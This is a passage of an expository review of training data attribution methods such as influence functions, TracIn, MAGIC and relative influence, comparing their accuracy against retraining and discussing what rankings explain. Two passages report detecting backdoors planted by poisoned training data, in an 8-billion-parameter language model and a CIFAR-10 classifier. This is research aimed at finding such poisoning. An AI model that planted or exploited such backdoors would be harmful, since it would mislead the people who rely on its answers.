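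Two methods can disagree because they estimate different quantities or because their approximations are inaccurate. To separate these causes, one experiment trained a logistic regression on small pictures of clothing, where each quantity could be calculated exactly. The ranking based on one gradient step was almost unrelated to the ranking based on moving to the new minimum. Ranking by the score for the correct class instead of the loss also changed the order considerably. When an approximation was compared with the exact value of the same quantity, the error grew with the size of the change. Two methods may therefore disagree even when both are accurate, and agreement doesn't establish accuracy because both may share the same error.

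The choice of behaviour also mattered in practice. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the labels wrong. They ranked the training images by how much each harmed predictions on a separate set with verified labels, and scored each ranking by how well it placed the mislabelled images first. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.2.

| Behaviour measured | TracIn | Influence function with LiSSA |
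|---|---|---|
| loss | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| score for the correct class | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| lead over the strongest wrong class | 0.47 | 0.59 |

The influence function looks clearly better than TracIn when behaviour is measured by the loss, the usual choice, but TracIn looks better when it is measured by the score for the correct class. A comparison of attribution methods that uses only one measure of behaviour may therefore reflect the choice of measure more than the quality of the methods.

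A language model with 8 billion parameters was given a backdoor through training examples that taught it to answer wrongly when a trigger appeared in a certain context. TracIn scored 0.48 at finding these examples when applied to the loss on the whole response, and 0.87 when applied to the score for the answer itself. The first result was lower because the response also contained an explanation, whose many words diluted the signal from the answer. For a similar reason, ordinary influence ranked legal texts highly for a malicious answer about revenge.

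### Methods that follow the training run

The influence formula uses only the final parameters. It can't detect that the model learned its second parameter from B, because the gradients at the end of training don't show this. Other methods use the training steps that led to the final parameters.

When gradient descent trains on example z at step t, it moves the parameters by −η∇L(z, θₜ), where η is the learning rate, the number that sets the length of each step. To first order, this lowers the loss on the query by η times the dot product of the two gradients. TracIn, which Garima Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds up these reductions over several checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training:

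Σ ηₜ ∇L(q, θₜ) · ∇L(z, θₜ).

A positive sum means that z was helpful. The method doesn't require a Hessian or that training has reached a minimum, and it counts B's contribution to the early steps, when the loss on B was still high. Checkpoints from when the loss is falling steadily are the most informative. After convergence, the gradients are so small that they add little.

TracIn leaves out the effect of later steps on the shift that z caused. If the loss has a curvature of h in some direction, each later step multiplies the shift in that direction by 1 − ηh. With η = 0.1 and h = 2 the factor is 0.8, so only 11 per cent of the shift remains after ten steps, but TracIn includes the full original shift. Methods that use unrolled differentiation include these factors by differentiating through the sequence of training steps.

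If the curvature h and the gradient g of z stay the same for K steps, and z contributes to each of them, the shifts add up to

g × (1 − (1 − ηh)^K) / h.

The table gives the multiplier of g for η = 0.1 and K = 100.

| Curvature h | TracIn (ηK) | Unrolled | Influence function (1/h) | Influence function with damping of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 9.5 | 100 | 9.1 |

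In the direction of high curvature, the unrolled result agrees with the influence function because 100 steps are enough to reach the new minimum. In the direction of low curvature, it is close to TracIn because the parameters have not had time to reach that minimum. Damping the influence function gives numbers similar to the unrolled result in both directions, so it imitates the effect of a limited number of steps. Damping is therefore more than a numerical convenience, although its value would have to match the length of training.

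As K grows, the unrolled multiplier approaches 1/h. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a more general version of this limit for training with random batches. Under their assumptions, influence functions approximate unrolled differentiation after long enough training, even if the loss isn't convex. This may explain why the formula works at all in networks that violate its original assumptions.

SOURCE, which Juhan Bae and colleagues proposed in 2024, approximates the same sum by treating the gradients and curvature as constant within each of a few segments of training.

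### Exact differentiation with MAGIC

MAGIC replaces these approximations with the exact derivative of the query's loss with respect to every example's weight. It works backwards through the training run, starting at the last step, where it computes how the loss would respond to a small change in the parameters. Each example in that step's batch moved the parameters by a known amount, so MAGIC can calculate its contribution. It then computes how the loss depends on the parameters one step earlier, and repeats the process back to the start of training. If an example appeared in several batches, MAGIC adds up its contributions.

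Ilyas and Engstrom require the randomness in training to be fixed, so that the same example weights always produce the same model. They also require training to be smooth, so that a small change in an example's weight changes the derivative only slightly. Doubling a small change in weight should then roughly double its effect. Many standard training recipes are not smooth in this sense. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that adjusting a recipe can often make it smooth, but the scores then describe the adjusted run.

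To test the method, they removed random sets of 1 per cent of the training examples and retrained with the same randomness. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best existing method. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than chance. The predictions were accurate in size as well as order. Quirke and colleagues measured a similar correlation, 0.98, for a fine-tuned GPT-2. Estimates can therefore agree closely with retraining in neural networks, at least when the comparison holds the randomness fixed.

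Even an exact derivative describes only the effect of small changes in weight. Suppose B has weight w, and training is gradual, so that the second parameter after time t is 1 − e^(−wt). At t = 5 and w = 1, the parameter is 0.993, but its derivative with respect to w is only 0.034, because a slightly lower weight still leaves enough time to learn B. Extrapolating from the derivative gives a fall of 0.034 when B is deleted, while the actual fall is 0.993. Such large errors are less likely in a large dataset, where the model can learn much the same thing from other examples, but users often most want to find the examples that nothing else can replace.

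### Accuracy and the training recipe

Many trajectory-based methods use formulas that assume plain gradient descent, but most modern networks are trained with AdamW. Deng, Hu and colleagues examined this mismatch in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026). AdamW keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and uses them to scale the step. It therefore moves two parameters with typical gradients of 10 and 0.1 by similar amounts, whereas plain gradient descent would move the first a hundred times as far. Removing an example also changes the running averages, so its effect carries over into later steps.

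Deng and colleagues derived an estimate that follows AdamW's updates and compared it with an unrolled estimate for plain gradient descent. They tested both against retraining with an example left out of a single step and the rest of the run unchanged. The table gives the rank correlations at the highest and lowest learning rates for each model.

| Model | Learning rate | Assuming plain gradient descent | Following AdamW |
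|---|---|---|---|
| fully connected network, MNIST | 10⁻³ | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| convolutional network, MNIST | 10⁻³ | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁴ | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, instructions | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The correct algorithm improved the estimates in every setting, but the learning rate often mattered more. At a learning rate of 10⁻³, even the corrected estimate for the convolutional network was almost useless. Each step of the calculation replaces a curve with a straight line, and longer steps make this approximation less accurate. The errors accumulate, so estimates for examples from early in training are less accurate than those for examples near the end. A lower learning rate also changes the model less over the same number of steps,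 so the best correlations may come partly from runs in which there was less to predict.

The study didn't test TracIn, SOURCE or MAGIC. Its results apply most clearly to TracIn, because TracIn also assumes plain gradient descent. MAGIC differentiates through whatever algorithm the training run used, so it doesn't make this assumption, but it still extrapolates from a derivative.

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested MAGIC on language models that learned arithmetic from scratch using a mixture of web text and synthetic examples. For a model with 86 million parameters, the derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent with each step backwards through training. Over the run's 30,518 steps, that growth multiplies the derivative by at least 10⁵², but the largest number that the usual 32-bit format can hold is about 3 × 10³⁸. Nearly 45 per cent of the scores were infinite or undefined.

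Limiting the size of the derivative at each step kept the scores finite but didn't make them accurate. Their rank correlations with the results of retraining were 0.22 and 0.17 for two random seeds. Lee and colleagues used only 12 retraining experiments per seed, too few to distinguish a modest correlation from chance, but enough to make a true correlation near 0.97 very unlikely. They also tried stronger damping in the training algorithm to stabilize the run, but the model then failed to learn the arithmetic.

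MAGIC's estimates correlated well with retraining over short stretches of training. In a model with 152 million parameters, Lee and colleagues attributed 100 steps at a time, starting from four checkpoints at which the model solved 0, 17, 89 and 174 of 200 test problems. The median correlation was at least 0.86 for each stretch and at least 0.99 for three of them. In the smaller model, the median correlation fell to −0.08 over a stretch of 400 steps, but the batch size also changed, so it is unclear which change was responsible. A plain comparison of gradients at a single checkpoint had almost no correlation with retraining.

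The accurate rankings held only for the run that produced them. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs with a different seed, batch size or training algorithm, the rank correlations between runs were at most 0.09. In every run, though, worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. A score can therefore be accurate for one model and still be almost useless for predicting which individual texts would matter if someone trained the model again.

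### Cost per query

The methods divide computation differently between queries and training examples. TracIn needs the gradient of each training example at every checkpoint, but these gradients can be compressed and stored. Each new query then requires computing its own gradient at every checkpoint and searching the stored ones. SOURCE also requires estimating the curvature in each segment, and Lee and colleagues left SOURCE out of their tests because it exceeded their computing budget.

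MAGIC needs a separate backward pass through the whole training run for each query. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out that this one pass can predict the effect of removing any set of training examples. Retraining without a certain example shows that example's effect on every query, but each example needs its own run. Tracing a single answer to its sources among a million texts would therefore take a million retraining runs, compared with one pass for MAGIC. Retraining needs only ten runs to measure how ten suspicious texts affect a thousand answers, while MAGIC needs a thousand passes. The 2026 paper aims to remove this disadvantage by recovering the scores for many queries together.

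## What a ranking of training examples explains and what it does not

Even a perfectly accurate influence score measures only how much the loss on one query would change if one training example were removed. Whether this explains the prediction depends on what the user wants to know. In 2017, Koh and Liang used influence scores to find faults in two datasets, and in both cases the scores provided most of the information the user needed.

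### Two faults that influence scores exposed

The training set in the hospital data included only four children, three of whom had been readmitted. The scores traced the model's errors on children to these four examples, and the feature-level formula then singled out the feature that marks a patient as a child.

The other dataset contained 4,147 training emails, each labelled as spam or legitimate. Koh and Liang flipped the labels of a random 10 per cent, trained a logistic regression on the words in each email, and compared different orders in which a person might check the labels. They assumed that this person had no test set, so they treated each email as its own query and ranked the emails by

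(1/n) ∇L(z) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The self-influence of a training example z estimates how much the loss on z would rise if the model were trained without it. In a test on emails, some of which had flipped labels, a simulated reviewer checked the emails with the highest self-influence first and corrected every flipped label it found. Over 40 repetitions, this uncovered the flipped labels faster than ranking the emails by training loss or checking them at random.

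Training loss is a less reliable signal because a model can partly memorize a wrong label. Suppose a flipped email contains a word that no other email contains. Its other words give the wrong label a score of −2, for a loss of 2.13. Training can raise the rare word's weight until the score is 0 and the loss is only 0.69. A correctly labelled but ambiguous email of common words may have the same loss, so ranking by loss can't separate the two. If the flipped email were removed from training, the rare word would have no weight and the loss on that email would return to 2.13. Removing the ambiguous email would change little, because many other emails determine the weights of its words.

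Several things made these cases easy. Both models were logistic regressions with a single minimum, and their features had names a person can understand, such as "child" or a particular word. Few examples were responsible for each error, and Koh and Liang had planted the faults themselves, so they knew which examples should rank highest. The simulated spam reviewer only had to decide whether an email was spam, without understanding any prediction, and it never got this wrong.

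The hospital case also shows that a ranking cannot include examples missing from the training data. Koh and Liang caused the model's errors by removing 20 children, and only the patients who remained have influence scores. The three readmitted children ranked as the most harmful, but their records were correct, and deleting them would leave the model with only one child to learn from. Adding more children is a better remedy, but to see this from the ranking, a reader has to notice that the top patients are children and that there are very few of them.

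### A hundred copies of one fact

The four children had a large influence on the prediction because no other patients in the training set provided the same information. When many examples repeat the same information, each one has very little influence.

Suppose one hundred identical training texts state the answer to a question, and the model gives the correct answer with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is a single parameter. Training minimizes the sum of the losses on the hundred texts plus a penalty of θ²/2, which gives θ = 3.36 and a probability of 0.966. The table compares the influence formula with retraining, using the question itself as the query.

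| Copies removed | Probability of the correct answer | Actual rise in loss | Sum of the influence scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.966 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| 50 | 0.944 | 0.024 | 0.013 |
| 90 | 0.837 | 0.144 | 0.024 |
| 99 | 0.599 | 0.478 | 0.026 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.659 | 0.027 |

Each score accurately gives the effect of removing one copy. But the model learned the answer only from the hundred copies, and their scores add up to 4 per cent of the effect of removing them all. In a larger model, a text with an influence of 0.001 would rank above each copy, even if it contributed far less than the hundred copies together.

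Karthikeyan K and Søgaard illustrate the same problem with a classifier that has two neighbouring training points on one side of its boundary. Removing either point alone hardly moves the boundary, but removing both changes it completely. They argue that calling these points uninfluential is misleading.

For exact copies, Koh and colleagues derive a correction. If m is the number of copies removed and h is the leverage of one copy, the predicted change in the model's score should be multiplied by

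1/(1 − mh).

Here h is 0.0076, so the factor is 1.008 for one copy and 4.25 for all hundred. The plain formula predicts that removing all hundred copies lowers θ by 0.79. Multiplying that by 4.25 gives the actual decrease, 3.36. The correction is exact here because only the quadratic penalty remains once the texts are removed. Using it requires knowing which texts are copies, but real datasets mostly contain paraphrases rather than exact copies.

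Another reply is to divide the credit using Shapley values, a concept from game theory. An example's Shapley value is the average effect of adding it, over all the orders in which the examples could be added. The values add up to the total effect, so each of the hundred identical texts receives 0.659/100, or 0.0066, about 25 times its influence score. Koh and colleagues note that influence functions can help approximate these values. Shapley values are a fairer basis for paying the owners of the texts, but unlike influence scores, they do not predict what would happen if one text were missing.

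### Scoring and finding groups

Sometimes the user knows the relevant groups in advance, for example because each group comes from a different source. For logistic regression, adding up the influence scores within each group ranks the groups well, although it often misjudges the sizes of their effects. Koh and colleagues tried this on two datasets with natural groups.

In one dataset, short hand-written rules had labelled texts according to whether a chemical causes a disease, and each group was the set of texts that one rule had labelled. Rules that labelled more texts had more influence on the test loss, but rules that labelled more accurately did not. Part of the reason is that each rule assigns only one of the two labels, so removing a rule that covers many texts shifts the balance between the classes. In the other dataset, crowdworkers had written sentences that agreed with, contradicted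 or were neutral towards a given sentence. Predicted and actual effects of removing a worker's sentences had rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.86, and the number of sentences a worker had written didn't predict their influence. These results apply to a simple model that chose the correct label out of three only half the time.

Basu, You and Feizi (2020), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, try to correct the sizes as well. They divide the sum of the individual scores by 1 − p, because removing a fraction p of the data gives each remaining example more weight. They then add a term that depends on how the group's average curvature differs from that of the whole dataset.

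For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6, the plain formula predicted that removing the 3 and the 6 would lower the mean by 0.75. Dividing this by 1 − p = 0.5 gives the true fall, 1.5. The added term is zero here because every number contributes the same curvature.

Basu and colleagues trained a logistic regression model on handwritten digits. When they removed more than 36 per cent of the training images at random, the new estimate's correlation with the results of retraining was nearly always at least 40 per cent higher than the old one's. For groups of images from the same class, it was at least 15 per cent higher at every group size. For a neural network with two hidden layers, neither estimate correlated significantly with the results of retraining.

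Finding the most influential group of training examples is harder than estimating the influence of a group already chosen. There are about 970 million ways to choose three of the 1,800 dog and fish photographs, too many to test by retraining. The usual shortcut is to rank the examples individually and take the top few. As *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) points out, this assumes that the examples' effects add up, and it may not find the most influential group.

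*Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) gives a small counterexample in which a line is fitted to five points. The task is to find the three points whose removal changes the slope most. Point A has the largest effect on its own, so a step-by-step search removes it first and can't undo that choice. But the slope changes most when A is kept and the three leftmost points are removed, which makes the line flat. Each of these three has less effect on its own than A. The plain influence formula ignores that removing them together takes away much of the curvature of the loss, which had limited how far the slope could move.

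In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) score whole sets of training examples by uncertainty instead of loss. They approximate the trained network with a statistical model in which two inputs are related if the network's output has similar gradients for both. One of their scores, information loss, measures how much uncertainty about the query's output increases when the set is missing from the training data. Another, information gain, measures how much that uncertainty decreases after training on the set alone.

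Selecting training examples by information gain gives a low score to a near-duplicate of an example already chosen. Suppose two identical training images each have a similarity of 0.8 to the query, and a third image, unrelated to them, has a similarity of 0.6. With a noise variance of 0.1, each identical image scores 0.58 and the third scores 0.33. After the method picks one of the identical images, the other's score falls to 0.03, so it picks the third image next. A ranking by individual scores would have put both identical images ahead of the third.

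The two scores suit different purposes. A handful of the hundred texts is enough to teach the model the answer, but all hundred must be removed before the model loses it. A user who wants a short, varied list of sources needs the smaller set, and a user who wants to remove what the model learned needs the full set. Tailor and colleagues tested their methods on both kinds of task using CIFAR-10. In one test, they planted a backdoor with 50 poisoned images per class and checked how many of the relevant 50 each method placed in its top 50. In another, they trained a new network on only 500 selected images.

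| Method | Poisoned images found | Accuracy with 500 images |
|---|---|---|
| random choice | 1% | 30.8% |
| TRAK | 1% | 15.7% |
| influence with EK-FAC | 6% | 23.2% |
| similarity of last-layer features | 98.5% | – |
| information gain | 97% | 35.3% |
| information loss | 100% | – |

In the backdoor test, simple similarity between individual images did almost as well as scoring sets jointly, so the result doesn't show that joint scoring helps. A more likely reason is that the network had learned the backdoor almost perfectly, which left the poisoned images with very little loss and therefore small loss gradients and small influence scores. Neither feature similarity nor the information scores use the training loss. In the test with 500 images, much of the shortfall of TRAK and influence came from choosing too many images of some classes. Giving every class an equal share helped them considerably,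 but information gain still did better.

A third test removed the selected examples and retrained the network to see whether the query's prediction changed. The information scores did best on two image datasets, with TRAK close behind on CIFAR-10. Influence with EK-FAC did best on a text task when few examples were removed. But the information scores have no sign, so they don't distinguish helpful examples from harmful ones.

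### Outliers at the top of many lists

Influence grows with an example's training loss, so a few badly fitted examples can rank highest for many unrelated queries. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) reports an extreme case for SST-2, a collection of sentences labelled positive or negative. Among the training sentences tested, the same two were the most influential for almost every query. These results came from training the finished model further, not from the influence formula, so approximation error in the formula can't explain them.

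Such an example can have a real effect that is useful to know about. Koh and Liang found a training photograph that contained both a dog and a fish. The frozen network gave its label a probability of 77 per cent, compared with at least 90 per cent for every other training photograph. By imperceptibly changing this one photograph, they flipped the network's prediction for 16 of 30 test photographs of the same dog. A photograph like this should appear near the top of a list used to check the training data for weak points. But it does little to explain why the network recognised a particular clownfish if it also ranks high for every other fish.

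Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, propose relative influence for this second purpose. It is, in one version, an example's influence on the query divided by the square root of its self-influence. An example that would change the model a great deal for all queries has a high self-influence, so its score shrinks. For logistic regression, the factor r, the probability that the model gives to the wrong label, appears in both parts of the fraction and cancels out. What remains, apart from factors that are the same for every training example, is

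(y_q y) × (x_q · H⁻¹x) / √(x · H⁻¹x).

The training label now affects only the sign of the score. Tailor and colleagues point out that this may explain why relative influence selects fewer outliers and mislabelled examples.

The ten photographs of fish and dogs show what the division removes. The query is again a new orange fish.

| Training photograph | Influence | Self-influence | Relative influence |
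|---|---|---|---|
| an orange fish or a brown dog | +0.025 | 0.025 | +0.16 |
| the orange dog or the grey fish | −0.100 | 0.400 | −0.16 |

The two exceptions have four times as much influence as the other photographs, which roughly matches what retraining shows, but all ten have the same relative influence. Relative influence therefore does not measure how much the prediction would change. It would also work poorly on the spam data, because it divides out self-influence, which is what exposed the flipped labels.

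Barshan and colleagues found that ordinary influence tended to select atypical or misclassified examples unrelated to the query, while relative influence selected examples that seemed more specific to it. They don't claim that either score is better for every purpose, and they suggest that a data scientist with faulty data may want to see both rankings.

### Which property of the example mattered

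A training photograph of a clownfish shows stripes, an orange body and a watery background from a certain camera angle. The photograph gets one influence score, which covers all of these features. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) describes a model that wrongly classifies a lion as an animal that doesn't eat meat. To explain this, the system shows a training image of a tiger. A person might assume that the model responded to both animals being big cats, when it actually responded to something else in the two pictures. The person would then wrongly predict how the model classifies other big cats.

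The feature-level formula can show what in a training example influenced a prediction when the features have names, as "child" did in the hospital data. For images, it highlights pixels, and someone still has to decide whether they represent stripes, colour or a fin.

Han and colleagues instead start with a suspected property and check whether it is common among the influential examples. Their language model classified whether one sentence follows from another. It correctly predicted that "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" implies "The secretary encouraged the manager". In the training pairs that most supported this answer, the two sentences shared many words, and in one pair they were identical. The model may therefore have relied on shared words rather than the grammar of the passive voice.

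To measure this, they calculated the share of words that the two sentences in each training pair had in common, then fitted a parabola to this share as a function of the pair's influence. A positive quadratic coefficient means the overlap tends to be high among both the most helpful and the most harmful pairs. The table gives the average coefficients, multiplied by 1,000.

| Queries | Coefficient for shared words |
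|---|---|
| test pairs built to share all their words, judged to follow | 3.28 |
| the same kind of pairs, judged not to follow | 3.30 |
| ordinary pairs | 0.65 |

The second row is informative because the model's answer alone would suggest that it had ignored the shared words. Han and colleagues took pairs in which the second sentence followed from the first and added "not" to the second sentence. The coefficient for shared words then fell from 3.05 to 0.53, and the one for negation rose from −1.13 to 0.27, so the influential examples changed with the query as expected. They still call such a pattern necessary but not sufficient evidence that the model used the property. For instance, pairs that share all their words may also be shorter than average, and the coefficient can't show which property mattered.

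Another test is to change the query and see how the ranking changes. In a sentiment task, Han and colleagues deleted the word that most supported the prediction, as measured by the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. On average, 65 per cent of the ten most influential training examples stayed in the top ten, compared with 84 per cent after they deleted a word of middling importance. The most supportive word therefore helped connect the query to its top examples. For the sentence pairs, 46 per cent stayed after they deleted the most supportive word, but only 33 per cent stayed after they deleted the word that counted most against the prediction. Single words seem to be a poor guide when the answer depends on how words relate to one another.

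A contrastive query narrows the question further, to why the model answered "fish" rather than "dog". One measures the fish score minus the dog score instead of the loss. Suppose a classifier has three classes, fish, dog and car. Training photograph A raises the fish and dog scores by 0.3 each, perhaps because it shows an eye. Photograph B raises the fish score by 0.1 and lowers the dog score by 0.1. A ranks higher for the fish score alone, but B ranks higher for the difference, because B adds 0.2 to it and A adds nothing.

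The contrast removes properties that fish and dogs share, but B may still differ from dogs in several ways. The contrast also makes little difference in the 2017 comparison, which had only two classes, because a two-class logistic regression already computes a single score for fish against dog. Concept Influence measures a concept directly, which is more specific but requires the user to know which concept to look for.

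### Where a model came from and how it computes

Koh and Liang distinguish their work from methods that explain how a fixed model arrives at a prediction. They ask instead where the model came from. A complete answer to one of these questions may not answer the other.

A trained linear SVM can be run in two ways. One program stores the support vectors, takes the dot product of each new photograph with every one of them, and adds up the weighted results. Another combines the support vectors into a single list of weights beforehand, so it needs only one dot product per new photograph and doesn't keep any training photographs. Both programs give the same prediction for every new photograph, whatever the training set. Removing a training photograph therefore has the same effect on both, and they rank the training photographs identically. Yet only the first program compares the new photograph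 with training photographs when it makes a prediction.

Different training data can also produce the same model. A model that predicts the mean of its training data predicts 3 whether the data are 1, 2, 3 and 6 or 3, 3, 3 and 3. Removing the 6 from the first dataset lowers the prediction to 2, while removing any one number from the second changes nothing. A ranking of training examples therefore can't be recovered from the finished model alone, because it also depends on the training data and the training method.

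Neural networks trained on the same data from different random starting points can produce very different rankings of the training examples. The small networks that Karthikeyan K and Søgaard trained this way all had an accuracy of at least 95 per cent, but the average rank correlation between their influence scores was 0.014 on one dataset and 0.004 on the other. The correlations were 0.037 and 0.004 when the scores came from actual leave-one-out retraining. The networks may still recognise characters in much the same way, using similar features, and differ only in which redundant examples happened to affect a particular prediction.

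When code that calculates slopes ranks highly for a question about slopes, the code probably helped the language model answer, but the ranking doesn't show whether the model applies the formula or uses a shortcut it also learned from the code. Similarly, Koh and Liang make a claim about what the Inception network detects when they say it picked up on the distinctive characteristics of clownfish. The two clownfish at the top of its list make this plausible, but a direct test would need to change the query, for example by painting over the stripes, or examine the network's features. Tailor and colleagues also contrast data-based explanations with attempts to understand a model's internal workings.

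A causal history is still the right kind of explanation for decisions about data, such as which labels to check or which source to drop. Predicting what the model will do with an unfamiliar input requires knowing something about how the model computes its outputs, and the ranking is only a source of hypotheses about that.

### What people make of the examples

People usually see a ranking as a few pictures or sentences rather than a table of estimated changes in loss, and they naturally look for a property that the examples share. The lion and the tiger show that people can infer the wrong property even if the score is accurate, because the property comes from the person and not from the score.

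Choosing examples because they look convincing could make this worse. For the clownfish, leaving out the dog images that helped the prediction would make the explanation easier to accept, but it would hide that the network learned the boundary from both classes. Relative influence could similarly hide an outlier that did determine the prediction.

Whether influential examples help people has to be tested, but researchers have so far mostly asked users about their needs and opinions. *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (2023) reports interviews with machine learning practitioners who work in high-risk applications. They generally liked the idea of understanding a model through its training data, but developers and end users had different priorities. The study recommends simple, intuitive tools and suggests examining how people and models could work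 together using such explanations. *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024) used a survey to gather input. Interviews and surveys can show what people want from a tool, but not whether they understand the model better after using it.

People can also come to trust a model more without understanding it better. Koh and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Zhou and colleagues as an example of using influence to improve trust. Greater trust is a benefit only if people trust the model more when it is right and less when it is wrong. Barshan and colleagues left a large user study to future work, and Han and colleagues did the same with the questions of how users interpret influential examples and whether seeing them establishes trust.

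A suitable experiment would show people a prediction with its most influential training examples, then ask them to predict the model's answers to new inputs. Other participants would see the nearest neighbours, random examples with the same label, or no examples. The new inputs should include cases where the obvious explanation is wrong, such as big cats that the model classifies correctly even though it misclassified the lion. If people who had seen the tiger did worse on these cases than people who had seen no examples, the explanation would have misled them, even if the influence score was accurate.

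Repeating the spam experiment with real reviewers would test whether the ranking helps people correct a model. Reviewers would sometimes overlook a wrong label or change a correct one, especially if they knew that the emails at the top of the list were under suspicion. One group would check emails in ranked order, and another would spend the same time on emails in random order. The ranking helps if the model retrained on the first group's corrections is more accurate than the model retrained on the second group's.
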